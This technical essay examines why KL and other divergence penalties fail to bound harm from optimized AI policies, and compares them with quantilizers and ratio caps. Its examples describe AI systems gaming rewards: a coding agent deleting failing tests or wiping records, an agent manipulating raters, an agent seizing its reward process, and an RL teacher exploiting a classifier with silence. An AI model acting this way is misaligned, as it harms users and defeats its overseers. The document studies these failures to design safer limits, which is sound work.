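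Sampling can't reach the far tail, so they also searched for high-scoring token sequences, using a method designed to find inputs that break a model's safety training. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's own text. Using it 1% of the time would add only 0.026 to the mean reward, at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, or about 520 nats per unit of reward. Heavy-tailed errors would have the opposite effect, allowing a large gain in reward for a small KL divergence. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence would sample from the top 1.6 actions in a million and gain far more reward.

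The evidence has limits. There are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and a better search might find one with a much higher reward. Each score is also the sum of error and utility, so a light tail in the scores suggests but does not prove a light tail in the error. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) points out that Kwa and colleagues did not fit the standard statistical model for values above a high threshold, or check whether its estimate of the tail's shape stays stable.

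A language model with a limited context length has finitely many outputs, so its reward has a maximum and cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a reward heavy-tailed in effect if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well. The maximum offers little protection, because even if no output in the power-law example could score above ten million, putting probability 0.0001 on scores above one million would still raise the mean to about 184.

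Later work mostly agrees that the scores have light tails on ordinary text. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examines the scores that an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model gave to a small model's attempts at competition mathematics. The full distributions were skewed and had several peaks, but a normal curve fitted the top 20% closely in all nine additional cases. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) models the scores for each prompt as a mixture of two normal distributions. Zhang and colleagues also describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts.

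Optimization can make the tail heavier. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to attack a Skywork reward model directly with token sequences, many of which read as nonsense. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became heavier than a normal distribution's, and a separate reward model's ratings rose and then fell. A light tail in the base policy's samples may therefore be weak evidence about outputs that only a trained attacker would find.

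A developer who has some correct answers to check against may learn more from whether the top-scoring responses are good than from the shape of the score distribution's tail. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a reward model and a task, using public data with known correct answers. In six of them, all coding tasks, the top eighth of responses by score were correct less often than average. In one of the six, picking the best of 32 programs by the scores of a 7-billion-parameter Starling model gave a correct program 16.5 percentage points less often than picking at random. A reward model's ordinary accuracy at ranking responses predicted very well where limiting n would improve results, while the spread of the scores in the upper tail did not help predict it.

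### Tails of task-based rewards

For many tasks, the reward has no heavy tail. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines rewards between 0 and 1, and for pass-or-fail tasks a single success probability describes their whole distribution. Theorem 1 can't apply to such rewards. The coding agent gains at most 1 by deleting a failing test. But a bounded reward doesn't limit harm that the reward leaves out, and losing the customer records could still do enormous harm.

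Open-ended tasks are more worrying, and *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* gives several reasons to expect heavy tails there. Financial returns and personal wealth are heavy-tailed. Agents trained in simulated physics have exploited bugs to reach values thousands of times larger than normal. If a person or another model rates an agent on an unlimited scale, the agent might manipulate the rater into giving it a huge score. The post's example is an agent that maximizes its expected wealth and so accepts a tiny chance of hacking its bank account or causing hyperinflation, either of which could leave it with more than 10¹⁰⁰ dollars. This evidence is indirect, since it comes from outcomes an agent might be rewarded for rather than from rewards measured in training, but it is still a good reason not to assume that the reassuring results from chat models apply to an agent whose reward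 is profit.

Bounding the reward has a drawback for such an agent. Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account, even though a huge loss is what its owner would most want it to avoid.

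## Which divergence limits which kind of harm

When rewards are heavy-tailed, a KL limit fails because a policy can get enormous scores from actions it almost never takes. A cost that nobody is maximizing can grow in the same way if it happens to accompany high scores. So whether limiting a divergence also limits expected harm depends on the distribution of the cost under the base policy, especially how large its rare values can get.

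### What each limit assumes about the cost

A policy's expected cost is an average over the base policy's actions, with each cost multiplied by the density ratio r(a):

policy's expected cost = Σ base(a) × r(a) × c(a)

To bound this sum, a developer needs both a limit on r and some knowledge of c. The more loosely the limit restricts large values of r, the more the developer must know about large values of c.

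Max-divergence requires the fewest assumptions about cost, only that the base policy's expected cost is finite. If the max-divergence is D, the quantilizer's guarantee holds with a factor of e^D, so the new policy's expected cost is at most e^D times the base policy's.

Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, depends on the average of a power of the ratio:

D_α = [1/(α − 1)] × ln Σ base(a) × r(a)^α

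Hölder's inequality bounds the average of a product by separate averages of powers. Applied to r and c, with s = α/(α − 1), it gives

policy's expected cost ≤ (e^(D_α) × average of c^s)^(1/s),

where the average of c^s is over the base policy's actions. Order 2 needs a finite average of c², order 11 needs one of c^1.1, and order 1.1 needs one of c¹¹. As α grows, s approaches 1 and the bound turns into the quantilizer's.

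Suppose the cost is at least 1 and exceeds x with probability x⁻² under the base policy, so that its mean is 2 and its variance is infinite. Order 2 then gives no bound. For order 3, the average of c^1.5 is 4, so the expected cost is at most (4 × e^(D₃))^(2/3). That comes to 2.52 even when the divergence is zero and the true figure is 2, so Hölder's inequality is somewhat loose for small divergences. (Definitions vary. Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013), in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, and *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (2019) divide by a further factor of α, which makes their figures smaller.)

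Chi-squared divergence is the variance of r under the base policy. Van Erven and Harremoës give its relation to order 2, which is D₂ = ln(1 + χ²). Because r averages 1 under the base policy, the rise in expected cost is

Σ base(a) × (r(a) − 1) × (c(a) − mean cost).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy with chi-squared divergence χ² from the base policy has an expected cost that exceeds the base policy's by at most √χ² times the standard deviation of the cost under the base policy. When χ² is zero, the bound equals the base policy's expected cost. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proves a lower bound on true reward for training with a chi-squared penalty, assuming that proxy and true reward are correlated under the base policy.

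For KL divergence, the bound comes from the Donsker–Varadhan formula. For every λ above zero,

policy's expected cost ≤ [KL(policy, base) + ln(average of e^(λc))] / λ.

This is the identity for the KL-penalized objective again, with the cost in place of the proxy reward and 1/λ in place of β. The worst policy at a given KL divergence is therefore the one a developer would get by training with the cost as the reward. The bound is finite only if the average of e^(λc) is finite for at least one λ, which means the cost must be light-tailed. If the cost follows an exponential distribution with a mean of $1, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.0128 nats can raise that mean to at most about $1.17. If the cost is heavy-tailed, the average of e^(λc) is infinite for every λ, and Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues, applied to cost instead of reward, shows that there is no limit on the mean cost.

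A limit on total variation distance (the largest change in the probability of any event) bounds expected harm only if there is a maximum harm that any action can do. If that maximum is C, expected harm rises by at most C times the distance. A limit on KL divergence gives the same kind of bound, by Pinsker's inequality. Without a maximum, moving even a tiny probability to a sufficiently harmful action can raise expected harm by any amount.

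A limit on KL(base, policy), which averages over the base policy's actions, also bounds expected harm only if harm has a maximum. Suppose a policy does something 1% of the time that the base policy never does, and otherwise copies the base policy. KL(policy, base) is then infinite, but KL(base, policy) is only −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. Limiting KL(base, policy) does protect the base policy's existing behaviour. The retrained coding agent has a KL(base, policy) of 0.073 nats, and any policy within that limit must still ask the user at least 1.9% of the time, compared with 9% for the base policy. A developer who worries about an agent dropping its safety checks might want such a limit, but it does little to stop new kinds of harm.

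| Limit on | Assumption about cost under the base policy | Upper bound on the policy's expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Max-divergence, D | Finite mean | e^D × mean |
| Rényi divergence of order α > 1 | Finite average of c^s, where s = α/(α − 1) | (e^(D_α) × average of c^s)^(1/s) |
| Chi-squared divergence, χ² | Finite variance | mean + √χ² × standard deviation |
| KL(policy, base) | Finite average of e^(λc) for some λ > 0 | [KL + ln(average of e^(λc))]/λ, at the best λ |
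| KL(base, policy) | Maximum cost C | mean + C × √(KL/2) |
| Total variation distance, TV | Maximum cost C | mean + C × TV |

The assumptions can't be weakened. For example, if the cost exceeds x with probability x^(−1.5), its variance is infinite. A policy that weights each base probability by c^0.6, where c is the cost, then has a finite chi-squared divergence but an infinite expected cost. If an agent follows this policy once in a million decisions and the base policy otherwise, its chi-squared divergence is close to zero, but its expected cost is still infinite.

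Researchers in other fields use a similar ranking when they estimate how one process would behave from samples of another. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three cases in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*: the density ratio has a maximum, it has no maximum but its square has a finite average, or even that average is infinite. They find the same concern under different names in molecular simulation, causal inference and reinforcement learning.

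### Why only a cap works for every cost

The quantilizer's guarantee holds for every non-negative cost, and no divergence in the table except max-divergence can give it. The proof covers a whole family of measures at once. An f-divergence has the form

Σ base(a) × f(r(a)),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. KL(policy, base) uses r ln r, KL(base, policy) uses −ln r, chi-squared uses (r − 1)², and total variation uses |r − 1|/2.

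Pick any ratio R, say a million. Suppose the base policy takes some action with probability p, and a new policy takes it R times as often and scales all other probabilities by the same factor. The f-divergence is

p × f(R) + (1 − p) × f[(1 − Rp)/(1 − p)].

As p goes to zero with R fixed at a million, the first term vanishes, because f(R) is a fixed finite number, and the second approaches f(1), which is zero. The divergence therefore goes to zero, although the policy still takes the action a million times as often as the base policy does. Rényi divergence of any finite order also goes to zero, because the average of r^α approaches 1 and its logarithm approaches zero. Max-divergence stays at ln R for every p.

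If this action carries all the cost, the policy's expected cost is R times the base policy's. Since R can be as large as we like, no positive limit on any of these divergences guarantees that expected cost stays within a fixed multiple of the base policy's. The proof assumes that f is finite for every finite ratio. An f that is infinite above a ratio of 100 would give a guarantee, but only because it caps the ratio directly.

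The next table gives the largest density ratio that a limit of 0.01 allows for an action of a given rarity. This limit doesn't represent the same amount of change in every row, but the differences in scale are far too small to explain the pattern.

| Limit of 0.01 on | Base probability 10⁻⁹ | Base probability 10⁻¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| Max-divergence | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Rényi divergence of order 100 | 1.24 | 1.52 |
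| Rényi divergence of order 10 | 6.3 | 50 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 3,163 | 10⁸ |
| KL(policy, base) | 795,000 | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| KL(base, policy) | 10⁷ | 10¹⁶ |
| Total variation distance | 10⁷ | 10¹⁶ |

Rényi divergences of high finite order limit the probability of rare events quite well. If an event has base probability p, Hölder's inequality limits its probability under the policy to (e^(D_α) × p)^(1 − 1/α), a bound that Atar and colleagues also derive. This is at most p^(−1/α) times what a ratio cap of e^(D_α) would allow. That extra factor is at most e, or about 2.7, once α is at least ln(1/p). Any order above about 21 is enough for a one-in-a-billion event, but an exact string with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁸² would need an order of about 1,340. So a developer strictly needs a ratio cap only when they can't say how rare the worst event is under the base policy.

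Every real system has some least probable action, which in principle puts a ceiling on the ratio. For a language model, that ceiling is too high to be useful. If the least likely long response has a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰, a chi-squared limit of 0.01 allows it to become 10⁹⁹⁹ times likelier.

### The one-in-a-billion action again

The agent that wipes the customer records once in a thousand tasks, instead of once in a billion, has a KL divergence of 0.0128 nats. Its chi-squared divergence is about 1,000, because the base probability of 10⁻⁹ is multiplied by the squared probability ratio of 10¹². Someone monitoring chi-squared would immediately see a serious problem. Huang and colleagues argue that KL regularization is too weak partly on these grounds. A small chi-squared divergence forces the KL divergence to be small, but chi-squared can be large even when the KL divergence is small.

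Still, a small chi-squared divergence doesn't guarantee safety. A divergence of 0.01 allows the agent to wipe the records about 3,000 times as often as the base policy does. If wiping them does $1 billion of damage, the base policy's expected cost is $1 per task, with a standard deviation of about $31,600. The bound on the agent's expected cost is therefore $1 plus a tenth of $31,600, or about $3,160 per task, and a policy that scales up only this action reaches it.

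Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, ran into the same difficulty in engineering when they studied how much the probability of a rare failure changes if a model's parameters are slightly wrong. The standard Cramér–Rao bound limits the relative change to the square root of the ratio of a variance to the event's probability. For a one-in-a-billion event, that multiplies the uncertainty by more than 31,000, and they call the bound "rather useless". Atar and colleagues similarly object that the Donsker–Varadhan formula bounds absolute errors, while people care about relative errors for rare events.

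A developer could stop a one-in-a-billion action from becoming more than ten times likelier by setting the chi-squared limit to about 8 × 10⁻⁸. But this limit would also rule out a 0.1-quantilizer whose cut-off falls between two actions. That quantilizer makes no action more than ten times likelier, yet its chi-squared divergence is 9, about 100 million times the limit. The limit has to be this strict because a modest increase on many common actions can produce the same chi-squared divergence as a huge increase on one rare action. A KL limit has the same problem.

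### Ratio caps with exceptions

A compromise is a ratio cap with exceptions, which may fail only on actions to which the policy gives total probability at most δ. A small KL divergence does imply this weaker cap.

By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity is at least t with probability at most its average divided by t. The log density ratio can be negative, so we apply the inequality to ln r − 1 + 1/r instead, which never is. Over the policy's own actions, ln r averages to the KL divergence and 1/r averages to at most 1, so the whole expression averages to at most the KL divergence. Wherever r is at least N, for N above e, the expression is at least ln N − 1. Hence

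probability that r ≥ N ≤ KL / (ln N − 1).

*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves this bound and shows that it is tight for a worst-case pair of distributions. The agent that wipes the records is nearly such a case. When N is a million and the KL divergence is 0.0128, the bound is 0.001, which is how often the agent wipes them.

The resulting caps are very weak. With a KL divergence of 1 nat, a developer who accepts exceptions 10% of the time gets a cap of about 60,000. At 1%, the cap is 7 × 10⁴³, and at 0.1% it is 5 × 10⁴³⁴. Halving the exception rate roughly squares the cap.

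Chen and colleagues found that the average and the tail of the log ratio can also move in opposite directions in practice. They compared a model's distribution with that of its training data on a graph-reasoning task. The KL divergence of the data from the model fell steadily during training, but the share of responses with a very large ratio sometimes rose. When they drew many samples per problem, that share predicted the model's success better than the KL divergence did.

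Information theorists call this kind of result a substate theorem. *A theorem about relative entropy of quantum states* (Jain, Radhakrishnan and Sen, 2007) gives a short proof for ordinary probabilities before turning to the much harder quantum case. If the KL divergence is k bits, then for any t above 1 the density ratio exceeds 2^(t(k+1)) with probability less than 1/t. Removing the actions that exceed this ratio and rescaling the probabilities of the rest gives a slightly altered policy. The base policy is a mixture that follows this altered policy with probability (t − 1)/(t × 2^(t(k+1))) and does something else otherwise. With k = 1 and t = 10, it follows the altered policy about once in 1.2 million decisions.

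The Quantum Substate Theorem was needed for a problem in which two parties exchange messages while trying to reveal little about their inputs. The leak is measured by mutual information, which is an average, but the proof requires one party to simulate the other's messages with a definite chance of success, and that takes a limit on the largest probability ratio. Jain and Nayak (2011), in *Short proofs of the Quantum Substate Theorem*, use the name "smooth relative min-entropy" for the logarithm of the smallest cap on this ratio that some nearby distribution satisfies. *Tight relations and equivalences between smooth relative entropies* (2025) improves the theorem by an additive term, but the cap still grows exponentially.

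What do the exceptions leave open? If no action costs more than C, then

policy's expected cost ≤ N × base policy's expected cost + δ × C.

The agent that wipes the records has a ratio cap of 1 with exceptions of 0.001, because it makes every other action slightly less likely. It looks almost perfect by this measure, but all of its harm comes from the exceptions. If the maximum cost C is $1 billion, they account for $1 million per task. Reducing that to $1 would require a δ of one in a billion, and at that δ, a KL divergence of 0.0128 nats implies a cap with more than five million digits. If the cost has no maximum, the exceptions can do unlimited harm however small δ is.

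### What a total-variation limit lets an optimizer do

A policy trained to score well will tend to put the exceptions where the proxy reward is highest, whereas exceptions that fell on actions at random might be tolerable. Cohen and colleagues proved that, under a limit on total variation, the policy with the highest expected reward raises the probability only of reward-optimal actions.

The proof is an exchange argument. Suppose the policy has raised the probability of some action although a better one is available. Move a small probability ε from the first action to the better one. Taking ε away from an action that was above its base probability brings the policy closer to the base policy by ε, and adding it elsewhere moves the policy away by at most ε. The new policy still satisfies the limit and earns more reward, which contradicts the assumption that the old one was the best. (Cohen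 and colleagues prove this for sequences of actions, where an action is optimal if it can lead to the highest expected total reward.)

So the best policy under a limit of 0.1 moves a probability of 0.1 from the lowest-scoring actions to the highest-scoring one. The coding agent with the failing test would stop asking the user (a drop of 0.09), repair the code slightly less often (a drop of 0.01) and delete the test 11% of the time instead of 1%. If wiping the customer records scored highest, the agent would do that 10% of the time, even if the base policy never did it.

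The same reasoning applies to a ratio cap with exceptions. If one very rare action has the highest reward, the best policy gives it the whole allowance of δ and behaves like a quantilizer with the rest of its probability. A developer should therefore judge δ by assuming that the policy will take the worst available action with probability δ.

### Average and worst-case ratios in privacy and copyright

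Data privacy researchers faced this choice earlier, and their main definition uses the worst case. An algorithm that learns from people's records is ε-differentially private if changing one record changes the probability of every possible output by a factor of at most e^ε. This means the max-divergence between the two output distributions is at most ε in both directions. A relaxed version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, lets the probability of any set of outputs exceed the e^ε bound by up to δ, much like a ratio cap with exceptions.

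The relaxed definition can allow an algorithm that exposes somebody every time it runs. Suppose an algorithm picks one of 1,000 people at random and publishes that person's full record. Changing any one record affects the output only if the algorithm picks that person, so the algorithm satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001. The definition is only reassuring if δ is far smaller than one divided by the number of people. The exceptions that δ allows an agent add up in the same way over its tasks, so with a δ of 0.001 and 1,000 tasks a day, the agent could wipe the records on most days.

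Vyas and colleagues liken their copyright guarantee based on max-divergence to pure differential privacy, and the one based on KL divergence, with its added δ, to the relaxed form. They also point out that privacy and copyright protection have different aims. Leaking a few bits about a patient can be a serious breach of privacy, while copying a few bits of a novel is not an infringement. Privacy also has to cover the trained model itself, whereas on their account a model that has memorized a novel does not infringe as long as it never outputs anything similar.

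The choice of divergence changes the model that the method produces. The method splits the training data so that each protected work appears in only one half, trains a model on each half, and combines the two models. For each output, the combined model uses the smaller of the two probabilities to limit max-divergence, or their geometric mean to limit KL divergence. In both cases it then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

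In their example, each of the two models recites one memorized work half the time and never produces the other model's work, and neither combined model ever copies either work. If each model instead has a tiny chance, say 10⁻¹², of producing the other's work by accident, the first combined model outputs a given work with probability 2 × 10⁻¹², twice as often as the model that never saw it. The second outputs it with probability 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, 1.4 million times as often as that model. Both combined models have a KL divergence of about 1 bit from each original model, so KL divergence doesn't distinguish them. The second model's probability, about one in 700,000, may be acceptable for an accidental copy but would be hard to accept for a catastrophe.

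Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that max-divergence may be too strict for some uses, because it can rule out models that are arguably still safe. As one alternative, they suggest applying the cap to a distribution close to the model's own, measuring closeness by how much the outputs would have to be edited. Exceptions to the cap would then have to be small edits rather than rare events. That makes sense for copying, where a slightly altered text is about as harmful as the original, but less sense for a coding agent, where changing one character in a command can determine whether it deletes a file or a whole directory.

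Even a strict cap on each answer can allow copying across many answers. *Near access-freeness*, the condition that Vyas and colleagues define, applies to one prompt at a time. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* shows that a user who sends a fixed series of prompts can recover a few bits of the training data from each answer and eventually reconstruct a protected work, although every answer respects the cap. The paper also proves that differentially private training does protect a user who would be unlikely to copy without access to the work, provided that the developer first removes duplicates of protected works from the data.

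## Long sequences of actions and learned reference policies

A user can get around a cap on each answer by collecting a few bits from each of many answers. A similar problem arises within one answer, because a language model picks its text one token at a time, and a cap that looks strict for one token permits almost anything over a page. A cap also limits harm only relative to the base policy, which is usually a model trained to imitate the behaviour people trust rather than that behaviour itself.

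### How limits build up over a response

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Its density ratio is therefore the product of the tokens' density ratios. Even if each token is at most 1.2 times as likely as under the base policy, a 500-token response can be 1.2⁵⁰⁰ times as likely, or about 4 × 10³⁹.

| Length in tokens | Largest ratio with a cap of 1.2 per token | Cap per token that guarantees an overall cap of 10 |
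|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38 | 1.12 |
| 100 | 83 million | 1.023 |
| 500 | 4 × 10³⁹ | 1.0046 |

KL divergence adds up instead of multiplying, because it is an average of logarithms:

KL(whole response) = sum over tokens of the average KL at that token

The KL divergence at each token is averaged over the text that the policy might have written up to that point. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens, which is enough to raise the probability of an outcome from one in a billion under the reference policy to 27%.

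The e⁹¹ figure is a worst case, in which the policy writes the most inflated token every time. Suppose the policy also can't make any token less than 1/1.2 times as likely. The KL divergence is then at most 0.0166 nats per token, or 8.3 nats for the response. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which applies to sums of bounded steps, a response written by the policy has at most a one-in-a-million chance of a log ratio above 29.7. *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) uses related results to track how much an algorithm reveals when it answers many questions about the same private data. Except with negligible probability, this amount grows more slowly than the number of questions.

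So a developer who accepts one exception in a million can replace e⁹¹ with about e³⁰, which is much smaller but still about 10 trillion.

### Quantilizing one decision at a time

Taylor gave an example in 2015 of how quantilizing each step differs from quantilizing the whole sequence. An agent plays two independent games. In each, it picks a number between 0 and 1 and receives that number as its reward. The base policy picks both numbers uniformly at random. If the agent quantilizes each game at 12.5%, both numbers are always at least 0.875. The base policy picks such a pair with probability 1/64, so a harm that occurs only with these pairs becomes 64 times as likely. If the agent instead ranks pairs of numbers by their total and samples from the top 12.5%, it picks uniformly among pairs that add up to at least 1.5, and no harm becomes more than eight times as likely as under the base policy.

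Quantilizing the games separately gives a higher average total (1.875 compared with 1.667), but only because it optimizes harder. Quantilizing the pair with the same cap of 64 gives 1.882.

The factor of 64 matters only if the harm depends on both numbers together. If the total harm is the sum of the harms from each game, each harm rises at most eightfold, and so does the total. An agent that handles many unrelated tasks could therefore quantilize each one separately without the factors multiplying.

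Even when harm is additive, a cap on each action's density ratio may not cap expected harm at the same multiple if earlier actions determine later situations. For example, a robot might pass 20 forks in a road, with a base policy that turns left or right at random. A robot that always turns left has a density ratio of only 2 at each fork, but it reaches the leftmost destination every time, while the base policy gets there about once in a million trips. If only that destination is harmful, expected harm rises about a millionfold. Preventing this requires a cap on how often the robot reaches each place, relative to the base policy.

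Taylor also warned against assuming that the total harm is the sum of the harms from each action. In Taylor's example, a trading system buys or sells one share every minute, and its base policy chooses at random. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million trades it runs the file as a program. If the trades spell out the source code of a hostile AI, the consequences are catastrophic, even though no single trade was more than twice as likely as under the base policy. A developer who assumed that harms add up would conclude that this system is at most twice as harmful as random trading. Taylor didn't expect independent quantilizing to produce such a sequence, and the example is contrived, but it proves that the assumption can fail badly. Harm from language models often has the same structure. No single token in a command that wipes a database does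 any damage alone, but if each token can be up to twice as likely as under the base policy, a 20-token command can become about a million times more likely.

### Which tokens reinforcement learning changes

In practice, training shifts some tokens by much larger factors than others. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, compared the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They measured how much the trained and original models' next-token predictions differed at each position in the trained models' solutions to competition mathematics problems. The difference was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for the version trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and at more than 98% for the more tightly constrained SimpleRL version.

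The few large changes account for nearly all of the improvement. When the original model wrote the solutions but the SimpleRL version chose the token wherever the two disagreed strongly, accuracy rose from 8% to 25%, the same as the SimpleRL version's own accuracy. This changed about 38 tokens per solution (under 4%). The reverse swap replaced about 29 tokens in each of the SimpleRL version's solutions with the original model's choices and brought accuracy back down to 8%. The DAPO version had improved much more, to about 45%, and recovering most of that gain took 280 changed tokens, while erasing it took 173.

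Most of the changes promoted a token that was already plausible. Where the models' predictions differed strongly, the trained model's most likely token was among the original model's three most likely more than 80% of the time for DAPO and 90% for SimpleRL. The original model had given that token a probability below 0.01 in only about 5% of these cases for DAPO and almost none for SimpleRL.

This slightly reduces the concern about probability ratios of a million on a single token. But modest changes to a small number of tokens can still multiply to a very large ratio. If 38 tokens in a response each become twice as likely and the rest stay the same, the whole response becomes about 270 billion times as likely.

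The measurements also provide little information about rare tokens. Meng and colleagues used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two and cannot exceed ln 2. A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a thousand adds only about 0.00035 nats, so it would count as no change. In the main analysis, they also dropped each model's least likely tokens before the comparison, though the pattern held when they used estimates of the full distributions. The study explains where ordinary gains in accuracy come from, but a developer would have to search for the largest density ratio separately.

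### When the base policy is an imitation

Suppose a company trusts its engineers, trains a model to imitate them, and uses that model as the base policy for a coding agent. The company can limit how far the agent's policy diverges from the imitator's, but it cares about how far the agent's policy diverges from the engineers' (the trusted policy).

Cohen and colleagues prove (Proposition 1) that the agent and the trusted policy can both have an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the imitator while the agent's KL divergence from the trusted policy is infinite. The proof needs only one action. If the engineers never wipe the customer records, and the imitator and the agent each do so once in a thousand tasks, then KL(agent, imitator) is zero and KL(engineers, imitator) is 0.001 nats, but KL(agent, engineers) is infinite.

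The argument still fails if the comparison between engineers and imitator is reversed. Suppose the engineers would wipe the records once in 10¹⁸ tasks, the imitator once in a billion and the agent once in a thousand. Then KL(agent, imitator) is 0.0128 nats and KL(imitator, engineers) is 0.00000002, but KL(agent, engineers) is 0.0335, well above the sum of the other two. So KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct distance between two points is never greater than the distance through a third.

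Max-divergence does have one. For every action,

agent(a)/trusted(a) = [agent(a)/imitator(a)] × [imitator(a)/trusted(a)].

If the first factor never exceeds R and the second never exceeds S, the product never exceeds R × S. Taking logarithms of the largest ratios gives

max-divergence(agent, trusted) ≤ max-divergence(agent, imitator) + max-divergence(imitator, trusted).

With a cap between the imitator and the trusted policy, a limit on KL(agent, imitator) would also limit KL(agent, trusted). Averaging the logarithm of the same product over the agent's actions shows that KL(agent, trusted) is at most KL(agent, imitator) plus max-divergence(imitator, trusted). *Renyi Differential Privacy* proves the corresponding inequality for every Rényi order above 1. KL(imitator, trusted) can't replace the max-divergence in this bound because it averages over the imitator's actions, and the agent may concentrate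 on the actions where the imitator is most wrong.

A quantilizer built on a learned model therefore also needs a cap on how much likelier the model makes any action than the engineers do. If q = 0.01 and that cap is 50, the quantilizer can make an action at most 5,000 times (100 × 50) likelier than the engineers do. In the example with 10¹⁸, the imitator is a billion times likelier than the engineers to wipe the records. A 0.01-quantilizer could then wipe them once in ten million tasks, which is 100 times as often as the imitator and 100 billion times as often as the engineers.

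Ordinary training doesn't provide the second cap. Training a model to predict people's text minimizes KL(trusted, imitator), which heavily penalizes giving too little probability to things people do but barely penalizes spreading a little probability over things they would never do. If the engineers never take some action and the imitator gives it any probability, the second ratio is infinite.

It is more realistic to assume that the imitator exceeds the second cap on some actions. If it gives those actions total probability δ, a quantilizer gives them at most δ/q. For example, if the imitator departs from trusted behaviour in one response per million, a 0.01-quantilizer built from it does so in at most one per 10,000. A policy limited only by the same KL divergence from the imitator, 4.6 nats, could do so 38% of the time.

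### What an ideal imitator can't rule out

Cohen and colleagues prove that no amount of data is guaranteed to remove these errors for an idealized learner called Solomonoff induction. It gives every computer program that could be producing the behaviour a prior probability that halves with each extra bit of length, then updates these probabilities on the data by Bayes' rule. Its prediction is the average of all the programs' predictions, weighted by their updated probabilities.

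Given a program that describes the engineers well, we can write a second program that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, such as the first task of 2040, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. The second program is longer because it has to specify the event, the reward and a method of searching for good actions. If the second program is Δ bits longer, its prior probability is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first.

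All the data come from before the event, and both programs predict them equally well, so no amount of data changes the programs' relative probability. The same construction works for every program the imitator considers, so when the event occurs, the reward-maximizing versions together have at least 2^(−Δ) of the total probability the imitator assigns to programs. The imitator therefore gives every future sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward maximizer gives it.

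An agent that starts maximizing reward at that moment therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ bits, however long it continues. Most of the divergence comes from the first few unusual actions. These raise the probability the imitator assigns to the engineers having switched to maximizing reward, so it also assigns a higher probability to further actions of the same kind. The agent can also leave its whole KL allowance unused until that moment, because copying the imitator adds no divergence.

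Replacing the KL limit with a cap on the density ratio doesn't solve this problem, because the proof bounds both. A density-ratio cap of 2^Δ relative to the imitator also permits the reward maximizer. A stricter cap still lowers the maximum probability of the switch proportionally. If the imitator makes the switch with probability one in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer over whole sequences makes it with probability at most one in 10,000, whereas a KL budget of 13.8 nats lets an agent make it every time.

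More data uses up the simple unprecedented events, but only very slowly. By Proposition 2, the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. This is because reaching a particular time step counts as an event, and however many steps have passed, some later step number has a short description, as a trillion does. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

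How worrying this is depends on the size of Δ. A budget of 20 nats is about 29 bits, or less than four characters of ordinary text, which is too short to express an event, a reward and a search procedure in any familiar programming language. So the theorem doesn't prove that a 20-nat budget is unsafe, but it does prove that the budget at which near-optimal reward becomes available stays almost constant as the data grow. That is bad for anyone planning to relax the budget as the imitator improves. Solomonoff induction is also impossible to compute, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is the main limitation of the result. They argue that a flaw in such careful reasoning should make us wary of real systems as their reasoning becomes more careful.

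The danger also depends on what maximizing the reward involves. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent whose most reliable way to get high reward is to take control of the process that assigns it, even if humans resist. The same theorem would not be worrying if the agent's reward-maximizing behavior were harmless.

### The teacher who said nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested whether a real model behaves anything like this by training an agent to play a teacher in conversation with a student. The open model Mixtral-8x7B generated the student's lines and was also the base policy for the teacher's. A small classifier scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and the agent's reward was the sum of these scores. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

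They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but couldn't get its strength right. Either the agent found a high-reward strategy and the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so strong that the agent learned nothing. So they built a network that can't exceed a set KL budget for the whole episode, and raised the budget gradually during training to 10 or 20 nats.

The agents learned to have the teacher say nothing. The student then usually says nothing back, and the classifier gives an empty reply a neutral 0.5. Short exchanges also leave room for more replies, which increases the total reward. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early to establish this pattern, after which continuing it added little KL divergence. It also used some of the budget to switch from double to single spacing, which fit more exchanges into the episode. A budget of 10 nats was too small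 for the agent to change the spacing or force silence every time, but it used nearly all of it to make silence more frequent.

GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the less optimized teacher.

| Comparison | Less optimized teacher judged better | Less optimized teacher judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model and 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
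| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

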